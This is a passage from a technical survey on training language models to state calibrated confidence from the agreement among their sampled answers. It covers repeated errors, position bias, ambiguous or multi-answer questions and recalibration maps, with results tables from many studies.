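Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, and of those six, four give 44, one gives 40 and one gives 38. The index is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six gave 44, it would be 1.

Models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Althoubi compared each Qwen3 model with and without reasoning, using the same parameters both times. The table shows the average index from eight samples per question.

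| Questions | 8B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

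The index is higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Part of this could be a selection effect, because a reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and the ones it does get wrong may be unusual. Althoubi therefore looked only at questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction.

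The model is also mostly wrong on far fewer questions when it reasons. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it, a 2.7-fold reduction. On multiple-choice questions, the reduction was only 1.4- to 1.6-fold.

Both effects matter for training, because a label is misleading only when the model is wrong and repeats the same wrong answer. Multiplying the share of mostly wrong questions by the collision index gives a rough estimate of the combined effect. For the 8B model on GPQA, the product is 0.34 × 0.77 = 0.26 with reasoning and 0.47 × 0.65 = 0.31 without it. On AIME, it is 0.17 × 0.26 = 0.04 with reasoning and 0.80 × 0.14 = 0.11 without it. The two averages cover somewhat different questions, so these products are only a guide, but they suggest that reasoning reduces repeated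 errors on mathematics and changes them little on multiple-choice questions.

With reasoning on, the trainer has fewer wrong answers to label, but agreement distinguishes them from correct ones slightly less well. For the 8B model, agreement's AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four collections combined, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. The 32B model showed the same pattern.

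### When stated confidence is already better

An agreement label can also predict correctness less well than the confidence it is meant to replace. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model, without special training, gave an answer and a confidence together, then answered the question three more times. The agreement score was the share of those three answers that matched the original. The researchers checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question.

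| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 99 | 9 | 8 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Wrong answers that all three samples repeated | 4 | 2 |

Each model made only eight or nine errors, so a single error can noticeably change the AUROC. The comparison also disadvantages agreement. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. The matching rule compared wording and marked seven right answers as wrong before the manual check, so it probably also missed some agreement between differently worded answers.

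Other comparisons of agreement and stated confidence gave mixed results. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation with correctness than the stated confidence of GPT-4.1 mini (0.31 against 0.21), but the intervals were wide. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) reports that stated confidence did worse than semantic entropy when both used the same amount of computation. In the earlier finding, however, stated confidence did better than agreement in models that reason at length.

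If Meyer and colleagues' result holds more widely, training a newer model towards agreement could remove useful information. Suppose a model states 95% on most of its right answers and 70% on an error it repeats every time. The agreement label is 1.0 for all these answers, so training penalizes the 70%, which was the only sign of the error. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors would get a label of 1.0.

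The trained model may discriminate better than its labels do. It states similar confidence on questions it represents similarly, so it may state less than 100% on a repeated error if its answers to similar questions vary. This may partly explain why agreement labels raised the AUROC on unfamiliar questions for both models in Xi and colleagues' experiment. But those models' original confidence discriminated much less well than the confidence Meyer and colleagues measured, so it had more room to improve.

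Before training a newer model, a trainer should grade a few hundred answers and compare the AUROC of agreement with that of the model's existing confidence.

### Why models repeat errors

Tan and colleagues don't establish why a model is consistently wrong, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. A preference for certain answer positions could also be a cause. Each possible cause is supported by a different kind of evidence.

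If many people believe something false, a model trained on their writing may learn it as firmly as a fact. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes of the model's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. Average entropy was low for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060). These results are consistent with models repeating popular mistakes, but the experiment did not trace any error to the training text.

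Misconceptions can't explain every confident error, because models also make confident errors on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examines errors on such questions and reports that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

**Position bias.** On multiple-choice questions, a model's samples may agree because it tends to pick a certain letter. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by asking each in its original order and in two random orders, with fifty samples per order. In the new orders, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini settled on the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. The drops in accuracy are uncertain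 with so few questions, but some of the agreement clearly came from the position of the answers.

A trainer can reduce this effect by shuffling the options before each sample and comparing the text of the chosen answers. A model that always picks C will then pick different answers, and agreement will fall to about a quarter on a four-option question.

Position bias explains only part of this, however. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a preference for certain letters in the errors of 24 models, but the result depended mainly on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Position bias also can't explain repeated errors on free-text trivia, or the effect of reasoning in Althoubi's experiment, where the options and parameters were the same in both modes.

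The most direct evidence comes from comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models that post-training has turned into assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew fifty samples per question at temperature 1 and compared the share that gave the most common answer with accuracy. The two matched closely in nearly all the base models they tested, as long as the models answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

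They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Because all three versions come from the same base model, this is better evidence that DPO worsens calibration than a comparison of unrelated models would be.

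Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by giving the answer less often, so training should remove the excess if the model can recognize such questions. Preference training doesn't penalize the excess in the same way, and a model may get more reward by always giving the answer most likely to please.

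Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models through the same three stages. The models that learned to reason at length lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, while the ordinary instruction-following models lost most of it during DPO. Their answers became more alike in meaning, though the wording still varied, so semantic clustering would show high agreement. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B gave ten identical answers more often than their accuracy justified.

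The results for base models also limit how large a role misconceptions can play. If agreement is well calibrated, nearly all answers with agreement close to 1.0 must be right, so repeated errors must be rare on average over those questions. They can still be common in a collection like TruthfulQA, which consists of questions chosen to invite them. A trainer with access to the base model could sample from it instead of the assistant, but the label would then describe the answers of a model that users never see.

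**Training on the model's own majority answers.** Rewarding a model for giving its majority answer, the one it samples most often, can make repeated errors worse. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B trained on its majority answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement among its samples rose much faster than in training on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose majority answers were almost all wrong before training. During training, the share of samples giving the majority answer approached one and accuracy fell to zero.

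Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on the answers it gave most often when they redrew the same chart in different styles, and accuracy fell in all five runs. These experiments trained the models' answers rather than their stated confidence, but confidence training has a milder form of the same problem when its loss covers the most common answer. If the trainer later samples the fine-tuned model again to make a second set of labels, the samples will agree on the old errors more often than before.

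### Checking against a second model

A different model might not make the same mistake, so a trainer could ask it the same questions and lower the confidence label where the two models disagree. This requires no answer key, but it works only if the models rarely share errors.

The two main findings on this seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

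| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The difference for Opus could still be due to chance, because it is based on only twelve questions.

Much of the conflict comes from the denominators. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama answered correctly. Ding's shares cover only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 is wrong on about half of GPQA, or roughly 23 of the 46 questions, so the six to ten shared errors are about a quarter to two-fifths of all its errors, still well above 9.6%. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the question format,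 since two models that both miss a four-option question have only three wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if Llama made it consistently.

Larger comparisons confirm that models share wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% if choosing at random) and 42% of the time on the other (13% at random). Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in how two models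 produce their answers help predict how often they fail together.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

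A second model can still improve the labels considerably. In the 100-question example, 70 answers had agreement of 1.0, and 50 of them (71%) were right. Suppose the second model gives 45 of the same 50 right answers. If it also repeats a tenth of the 20 errors, as in Tan and colleagues' comparison, the two models share 45 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 96% of the shared answers are right. If it repeats two-fifths of the errors, they share 8 wrong answers, and 85% are right. Both figures are better than 71%, but a label of 1.0 would still be too high. The check also lowers the labels on the five right answers that the second model missed.

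The trainer could use the second model's samples in the label itself. If the first model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples and the second does in two of ten, pooling the samples gives 12/20, or 0.6. Pooling is reasonable if the trainer wants confidence to track correctness, but not if the model is meant to report its own consistency, because the label no longer estimates how often the first model repeats its answer.

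Tan and colleagues used a second model without comparing answers. They ran the first model's answer through it and trained a probe on the resulting internal activations, then combined this probe's score with that of a probe on the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped Qwen2.5-7B, though larger models helped more. Training the probes requires graded answers, but the second model only has to process each new answer once, without generating any samples.

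## When the model is inconsistently right

An agreement label can also be far too low. Suppose someone asks a model ten times to name a moon of Jupiter, and it answers Io four times, Europa three times and Ganymede three times. All ten answers are right, but the label for Io is 0.4, so fine-tuning would train the model to state 40% confidence in a correct answer.

Low agreement on a right answer can have four causes. The table gives invented samples for each, with a test that identifies it.

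| Cause | Ten samples | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | "Name a moon of Jupiter": Io 4, Europa 3, Ganymede 3 | grade each group separately | more than one group is right |
| Ambiguous question | "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?": 256 six times, 21 four times | write one clear question for each reading and sample again | agreement is high on each new question |
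| Clustering split one answer | "1998" five times, "1 October 1998" five times | have a person or a better judge compare the largest groups | the groups mean the same |
| Unreliable retrieval | A 4, B 3, C 3, where B is right | show the model A, B and C in random order and ask which is right | it picks B much more often than it generates B |

Trainers should check the clustering first, because an answer split across clusters can look like any of the other cases and the check needs no answer key. If none of the tests explains the low agreement, the model was probably guessing, and low confidence is correct even if the guess is right.

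### Several right answers

When a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, it may give each with probability 1/N. Agreement will then be about 0.5 for "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" and about 0.1 for a question with ten good answers. Suppose the model is asked to name a moon of Jupiter, and it answers Io in 40% of samples and one of two other moons in the rest. Agreement on Io is 0.4. A correctness label would be 1.0 if the answer key lists all three moons, but also 0.4 if it lists only Io.

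*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and the third leaves out information needed to answer it. The paper scored each measure of confidence by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how well the measure picks out wrong answers to discard. The PRR is 0 if answers are discarded at random and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any right one. The table gives averages for five models.

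| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Agreement lost about a quarter of its value when questions had several right answers, although the models answered them about as accurately as questions with one. Stated confidence lost more than half, so a trainer can't avoid the problem by keeping the model's original confidence. However, stated confidence lost little of its value for GPT-4.1, while it collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B.

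No better formula for agreement can solve this, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They define a model's ignorance as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the model's distribution, p:

ignorance = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) ÷ p(y)]

In the example, p is 0.4 for Io and 0.3 for each of the other moons. If the true distribution is the same, the ignorance is zero. If Europa is the only right answer, the ignorance is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The samples are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only their proportions must give both the same score. The proof doesn't rule out methods that also use the content of the question and the answers.

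Tomov and colleagues also tested this on questions with several correct answers, estimating the true distribution of answers from how often Wikipedia supports each one. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen. They calculated how often, of two questions, the one with higher semantic entropy was also the one on which the model was more ignorant. Chance would give 0.5. Across six models, the result was 0.73 to 0.91 on ordinary trivia, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on another.

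These results make agreement look worse than it is for most purposes. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, but it scores poorly on this measure because its answers don't match Wikipedia's proportions. Goloburda and colleagues graded each answer as right or wrong, which is closer to what a user wants to know, and found a smaller loss.

### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can also lower agreement if the model switches between readings. When the question is how many levels Pac-Man has, a valid answer can be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to predict errors from semantic entropy. The network put the chance of an error on the Pac-Man question at 73.8% because it treated the variety of answers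 as a sign of ignorance.

Often, though, a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, and agreement stays high. In experiments by Goloburda and colleagues, models almost never asked for clarification, and they were less uncertain on ambiguous questions than on clear questions they got wrong. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 both on questions with one reading and on questions with several. An answer based on a reading the user didn't intend may therefore get a high confidence label.

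Estimates of how many questions are ambiguous depend heavily on the labeling method. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite estimates of over 50% for questions people typed into Google and about 16% for TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection. But the accuracies they report for clear, ambiguous, and all TriviaQA questions imply that their automatic labels marked nearly half as ambiguous.

### Unreliable retrieval and lucky answers

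The fourth cause is harder to identify because the question has one clear answer and the model gives it only sometimes. Suppose the model answers A four times, B three times and C three times, and B is right. A trainer can give the whole question one label or label each answer separately:

| Label | A | B | C | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement for the question | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% confidence, whichever answer the model gives |
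| Correctness for the question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% confidence, whichever answer the model gives |
| Agreement for each answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | slightly more confidence in A than in B |
| Correctness of each answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | high confidence in B alone, if the model can tell the answers apart |

A confidence of 30% in B is too low if the model can reliably identify B as the right answer when given all three. If it has no better grounds for B than for A or C, then B is a lucky guess and 30% is the right confidence.

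The method in the last row of the table can work whether or not the model can distinguish the answers. If the trainer uses all ten samples as examples, three have a label of 1 and seven have a label of 0. A model that can distinguish the answers will learn to be confident only in B, while one that can't will learn the average, 0.3, if the loss is squared error. With cross-entropy, the second model would state 0% under greedy decoding. The trainer should check the result on new questions, because the model might just memorize that B is right.

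Models sometimes encode which answer is correct even when they rarely give it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model assigned a probability of 0.76 to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and only 0.01 to Volvo. Yet a probe of its internal activations ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers.

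Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked at how such cases differ from other errors. They drew thirty samples per trivia question at temperature 1 and sorted the results into types, including these:

- **Consistently correct:** at least half of the samples are right.
- **Consistently incorrect:** at least half give the same wrong answer.
- **Two competing:** a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by no more than five.
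- **Many answers:** the samples contain more than ten different answers.

If twelve of a question's thirty samples are right and fourteen give the same wrong answer, the question is of the "two competing" type and its agreement label is 14/30, or 0.47. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose one of the thirty answers. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The gains were large on questions with two competing answers, many different answers, or mostly wrong answers. The model evidently had information about the right answer that its sampling frequencies did not reflect.

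The probe worked best on activations from the words of the answer. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.85 there and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had answered. This may explain why Xi and colleagues' probe, which used activations from just before the answer, was poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues found much less recognition on harder questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The table gives averages for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

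| Answer chosen | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Probe's choice | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the right answer added if no sample had it | 32.0% |
| Any right answer among the samples | 44.3% |

On about 22% of the questions, the right answer was among the samples but was not the most common one. The probe gained less than two percentage points over picking the most common answer, so it missed nearly all of these right answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such answers could be guesses, for which low confidence would be correct.

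The two studies' findings are consistent if right answers that appear often are easier to recognize than those that appear once or twice in a thousand samples. In Orgad and colleagues' "two competing" type, the right answer makes up at least a sixth of the samples. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and probes, and neither tested models larger than 9 billion parameters.

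A correctness label for the whole question can understate confidence in the answer a user sees. In the table, these labels would average 13.3%, the accuracy of a random sample, but the greedy answer is right 21.2% of the time. For Gemma, the figures are 11.3% and 22.7%. Attaching these labels to Gemma's greedy answers in training would make it about half as confident as it should be on average.

Some knowledge never appears in the samples. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although none of the 1,000 samples contained it. Sampling more answers is unlikely to help with these questions, and the right answer's agreement fraction would be zero.

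### What low labels cost

The harm from a low label depends on what a system does when the model states low confidence. Suppose a system looks up every answer with a stated confidence below 70%, and the model gives 200 answers at 40%. Half are to questions with one right answer, and 40 of those are right. The other half are to questions like the one about moons, and all 100 are right. The system looks up all 200 answers, but if the model's confidence were accurate on the second group, it would look up only the first 100.

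When a needless look-up does much less harm than a wrong answer, say a tenth as much, labels that are too low are usually a less serious failure than repeated errors stated with full confidence. If the system refuses to answer instead of looking the answer up, the user loses 140 right answers. If it only adds a hedge, users will find that 70% of its "40%" answers are right and may start to ignore the hedge, including on the 60 answers that are wrong.

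A low number also doesn't show which response would help. Goloburda and colleagues recommend that the model refuse or look up the answer when it lacks knowledge, and ask a clarifying question when the input is ambiguous. When several answers are right, the model can give one of them.

These experiments don't show how much needless doubt a model would learn from low labels. Goloburda, Tomov and Yang all tested models without fine-tuning them on agreement labels, and none counted extra refusals or look-ups. The doubt could also spread beyond the mislabeled questions. If most questions that begin "Name a" have low labels, the model may become less confident even on those with a single answer.

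### Remedies

A trainer can try to remove ambiguous questions before labelling, but they are hard to detect. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier attempts to detect them by prompting a model were mostly no better than random guessing. Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead trained a classifier, which had an AUROC of about 0.72 on human-labelled questions and 0.62 on trivia.

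If 16% of the questions are ambiguous, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.72 is a poor basis for discarding data. It might catch 65% of the ambiguous questions and wrongly flag 35% of the clear ones. It would then flag 40% of the collection, and only about a quarter of the flagged questions would be ambiguous.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the classifier's score as an extra input for predicting errors. On the human-labeled questions, it raised the PRR of semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B from 0.42 to 0.51, while the true ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.47. On trivia, it raised the PRR of a much weaker uncertainty measure from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels used to train the classifier left it at 0.20. The score must therefore contain information about errors besides ambiguity, and the benefit of knowing that a question is ambiguous is probably closer to the smaller gain from the true labels.

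Questions with several right answers are easier to find, because many contain phrases such as "name one" or "an example of". The trainer can rewrite them rather than discard them. Goloburda and colleagues had GPT-5 add a detail that left only one valid answer, and people checked the results. For example, "Name a moon of Jupiter" could become "Which moon of Jupiter has the most active volcanoes?" (Io). The trainer still needs some of the original questions, with suitable labels, or the model won't learn what confidence to state on such questions.

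**Asking for all valid answers.** The trainer can prompt the model several times to list every valid answer, then label each answer with the share of lists that contain it. Suppose ten lists of Jupiter's moons include Io and Europa every time, Ganymede nine times and Titan, a moon of Saturn, once. The labels are then 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. This is better than the rule Eikema and colleagues use, which counts answers as agreeing if they don't contradict each other. Their rule would give Io a label of 1.0 but could also give Titan 1.0, because "Titan is a moon of Jupiter" doesn't contradict "Io is a moon of Jupiter".

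Yang and colleagues provide evidence that asking for a list of answers works. They sampled five responses per question from each of five models, asking for all the answers when there were several. The average AUROC of agreement was 0.78 on questions with several answers and 0.79 on questions with one. This is compatible with the near-chance results of Tomov and colleagues, because they asked for one answer at a time and measured something other than correctness.

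Their main measure of correctness was the share of listed answers that were right, so a list could score well even if it left out most of the valid ones. Omissions matter more when agreement between lists sets the confidence labels. If a question has fifty right answers and the model lists a different ten each time, each answer may appear in only a fifth of the lists and get a low confidence label despite being right. The trainer can reserve this method for questions with few enough right answers to list in full.

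**Scoring each answer.** The trainer can also ask the model several times whether each sampled answer is right, and use the share of "yes" replies as that answer's label. In the moons example, Io, Europa and Ganymede could all get 1.0. An answer the model retrieves unreliably could also get a higher label than its frequency would give it. The method suits a trainer who wants confidence to reflect correctness rather than repetition.

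The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Gekhman and colleagues found that P(True), the model's own judgement of an answer, ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the probability of generating them did, for all three models and all four kinds of question. But in Taubenfeld and colleagues' comparison, P(True) did only modestly better than chance. For the Volvo B58, Gemma gave a P(True) of 0.98 to both the right answer, "Volvo Buses", and the wrong answer, "BMW Group", so the remedy would have raised the label for the wrong answer as much as for the right one.

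## Correcting agreement labels with graded answers

A trainer who can grade some of a model's answers can measure how often the model is right at each level of agreement and use that accuracy as the label. The function that turns an agreement fraction into an accuracy is called a recalibration map. It corrects the stated confidence on average, but it gives a repeated error the same label as a right answer repeated equally often. Training the model directly on grades can separate some of these errors from right answers, and in one large experiment a thousand graded questions were enough to make a big difference.

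### Fitting the map

1. Sample ten answers to each question, find the modal answer and compute the agreement label as before.
2. Grade the modal answer for some of the questions.
3. At each agreement level, divide the number of right modal answers by the number graded.
4. Replace every agreement label with the accuracy at its level, including the labels of questions that nobody has graded.

The fourth step reduces the number of answers that need grading, because a few hundred grades can correct the labels of any number of similar questions. Each graded question also needs only one grade, for its modal answer, whereas a correctness label requires grading every sample.

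In the earlier example of 100 questions, the map has two levels:

| Agreement label | Right answers | Corrected label | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 of 70 | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 10 of 30 | 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.51 |

If the model learns the corrected labels perfectly, its confidence equals its accuracy at both levels, and the ECE falls from 0.22 to 0. An ECE of 0 is guaranteed only on the questions used to fit the map. The intervals show how far off the labels could be on new questions. The trainer should therefore fit the map on part of the graded answers and measure the ECE on the rest.

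Ten samples allow up to ten levels, and some will be rare. When accuracy at a level is around 70%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 graded answers. If questions were graded at random, most of the grading would go to full agreement, which is usually the most common level. Grading the same number of questions at every level, chosen at random within each, is more efficient. This doesn't bias the map, because the accuracy at one level doesn't depend on how many questions are at the others.

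With few grades, the map can dip by chance, for example from 0.70 at an agreement of 0.8 to 0.65 at 0.9. Isotonic regression removes such dips by merging neighbouring levels until the map never decreases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the agreement s:

a(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αs + β))

It estimates only two numbers, α and β, so it needs fewer grades, but it will be wrong if the true relation has a different shape.

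A map also applies only to the model and the kind of question it was fitted on. Steyvers and colleagues measured the ECE of ten-sample agreement for three models on the same three collections. MMLU-Pro consists of college-level exam questions, mostly with ten options, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
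| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 VL 30B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

A map that corrected GPT-4.1-mini's agreement on exam questions would make it badly underconfident on trivia. In *Graph-Based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored Llama 3 8B's answers to CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a passage, by how similar the sampled answers were. The scores had an ECE of 0.091. A Platt curve fitted on answers to the same kind of question lowered the ECE to 0.041, but a curve fitted on trivia gave 0.095, no better than using no map.

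### Why the ranking stays the same

As the 100-question example showed, correcting the labels leaves the AUROC unchanged. This holds for any map that always increases. Take a right answer with agreement s₁ and a wrong one with agreement s₂:

- If s₁ > s₂, then a(s₁) > a(s₂).
- If s₁ = s₂, then a(s₁) = a(s₂).
- If s₁ < s₂, then a(s₁) < a(s₂).

Correcting the labels with a strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence. A map that merges levels creates new ties, which can raise or lower the AUROC slightly. A map that decreases somewhere can reverse the order of some pairs, which improves the AUROC if the model really is less accurate at the higher level. Usually, though, a decrease means that too few answers were graded.

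Li and colleagues applied isotonic regression and Platt scaling to the similarity scores of two models on two datasets. ECE fell in seven of the eight cases, in one of them from 0.202 to 0.037, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.02. Someone who trains a model and reports only ECE could mistake such a result for evidence that the model has learned to recognize its errors.

### Fine-tuning on corrected labels

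Steyvers and colleagues used a map of this kind to make their training labels. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For exam questions and mathematics, they compared the answers directly. For trivia, GPT-4.1 grouped the answers by meaning and GPT-4o graded the modal answer. In an earlier check on 336 trivia questions, GPT-4o's grades had matched human grades 97% of the time. The target confidence was

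ĉ = a(s) + ε

where a(s) is the accuracy observed at agreement s in that collection and ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. They give the example of an exam question with agreement of 0.8, where the accuracy might be only 0.35. The model would then learn to state between 30% and 40% instead of 80%.

The table shows the results of training on all three collections together, with 2,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA. The last three collections in the table were not used in training. TruthfulQA here offers two options, the truth and a popular false belief. MetaMedQA contains medical cases, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

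| Test questions | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, ECE | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
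| MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

On familiar kinds of question, the trained models distinguish correct from incorrect answers nearly as well using one answer as agreement does using ten. For GPT-4.1-mini, agreement had an AUROC of 0.71 on the exam questions, 0.80 on mathematics and 0.79 on trivia. The trained model scored slightly lower on the exam questions and mathematics but higher on trivia, at 0.86, so it can do better than the labels it learned from.

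The gains are smaller on unfamiliar questions, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse for both models. One possible reason is that the models learned to state low confidence from hard training questions and still did so on TruthfulQA, where they are right about 80% of the time. The ECE alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

Training on a single collection was riskier. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.38 on the mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 21% to 6%. Accuracy hardly changed across the tests on familiar questions.

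**Leaving out the map.** To see what the map contributed, the researchers also trained GPT-4.1-mini on plain agreement labels, one collection at a time:

| Collection | ECE without map | ECE with map | AUROC without map | AUROC with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The map removed most of the remaining calibration error and left the AUROC about the same. Even without the map, the AUROC rose well above the original 0.52, 0.53 and 0.75, so the model learned to rank its answers from agreement alone. Plain agreement labels also cut the ECE roughly in half, and the grades were needed only to set the right level of confidence.

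The size of these effects depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They removed questions with full agreement from both the training and test sets until that level was no longer much more common than the next. This lowered the share of test questions whose modal answer was correct from 54% to 31% on MMLU-Pro, from 46% to 23% on GSM8K and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA.

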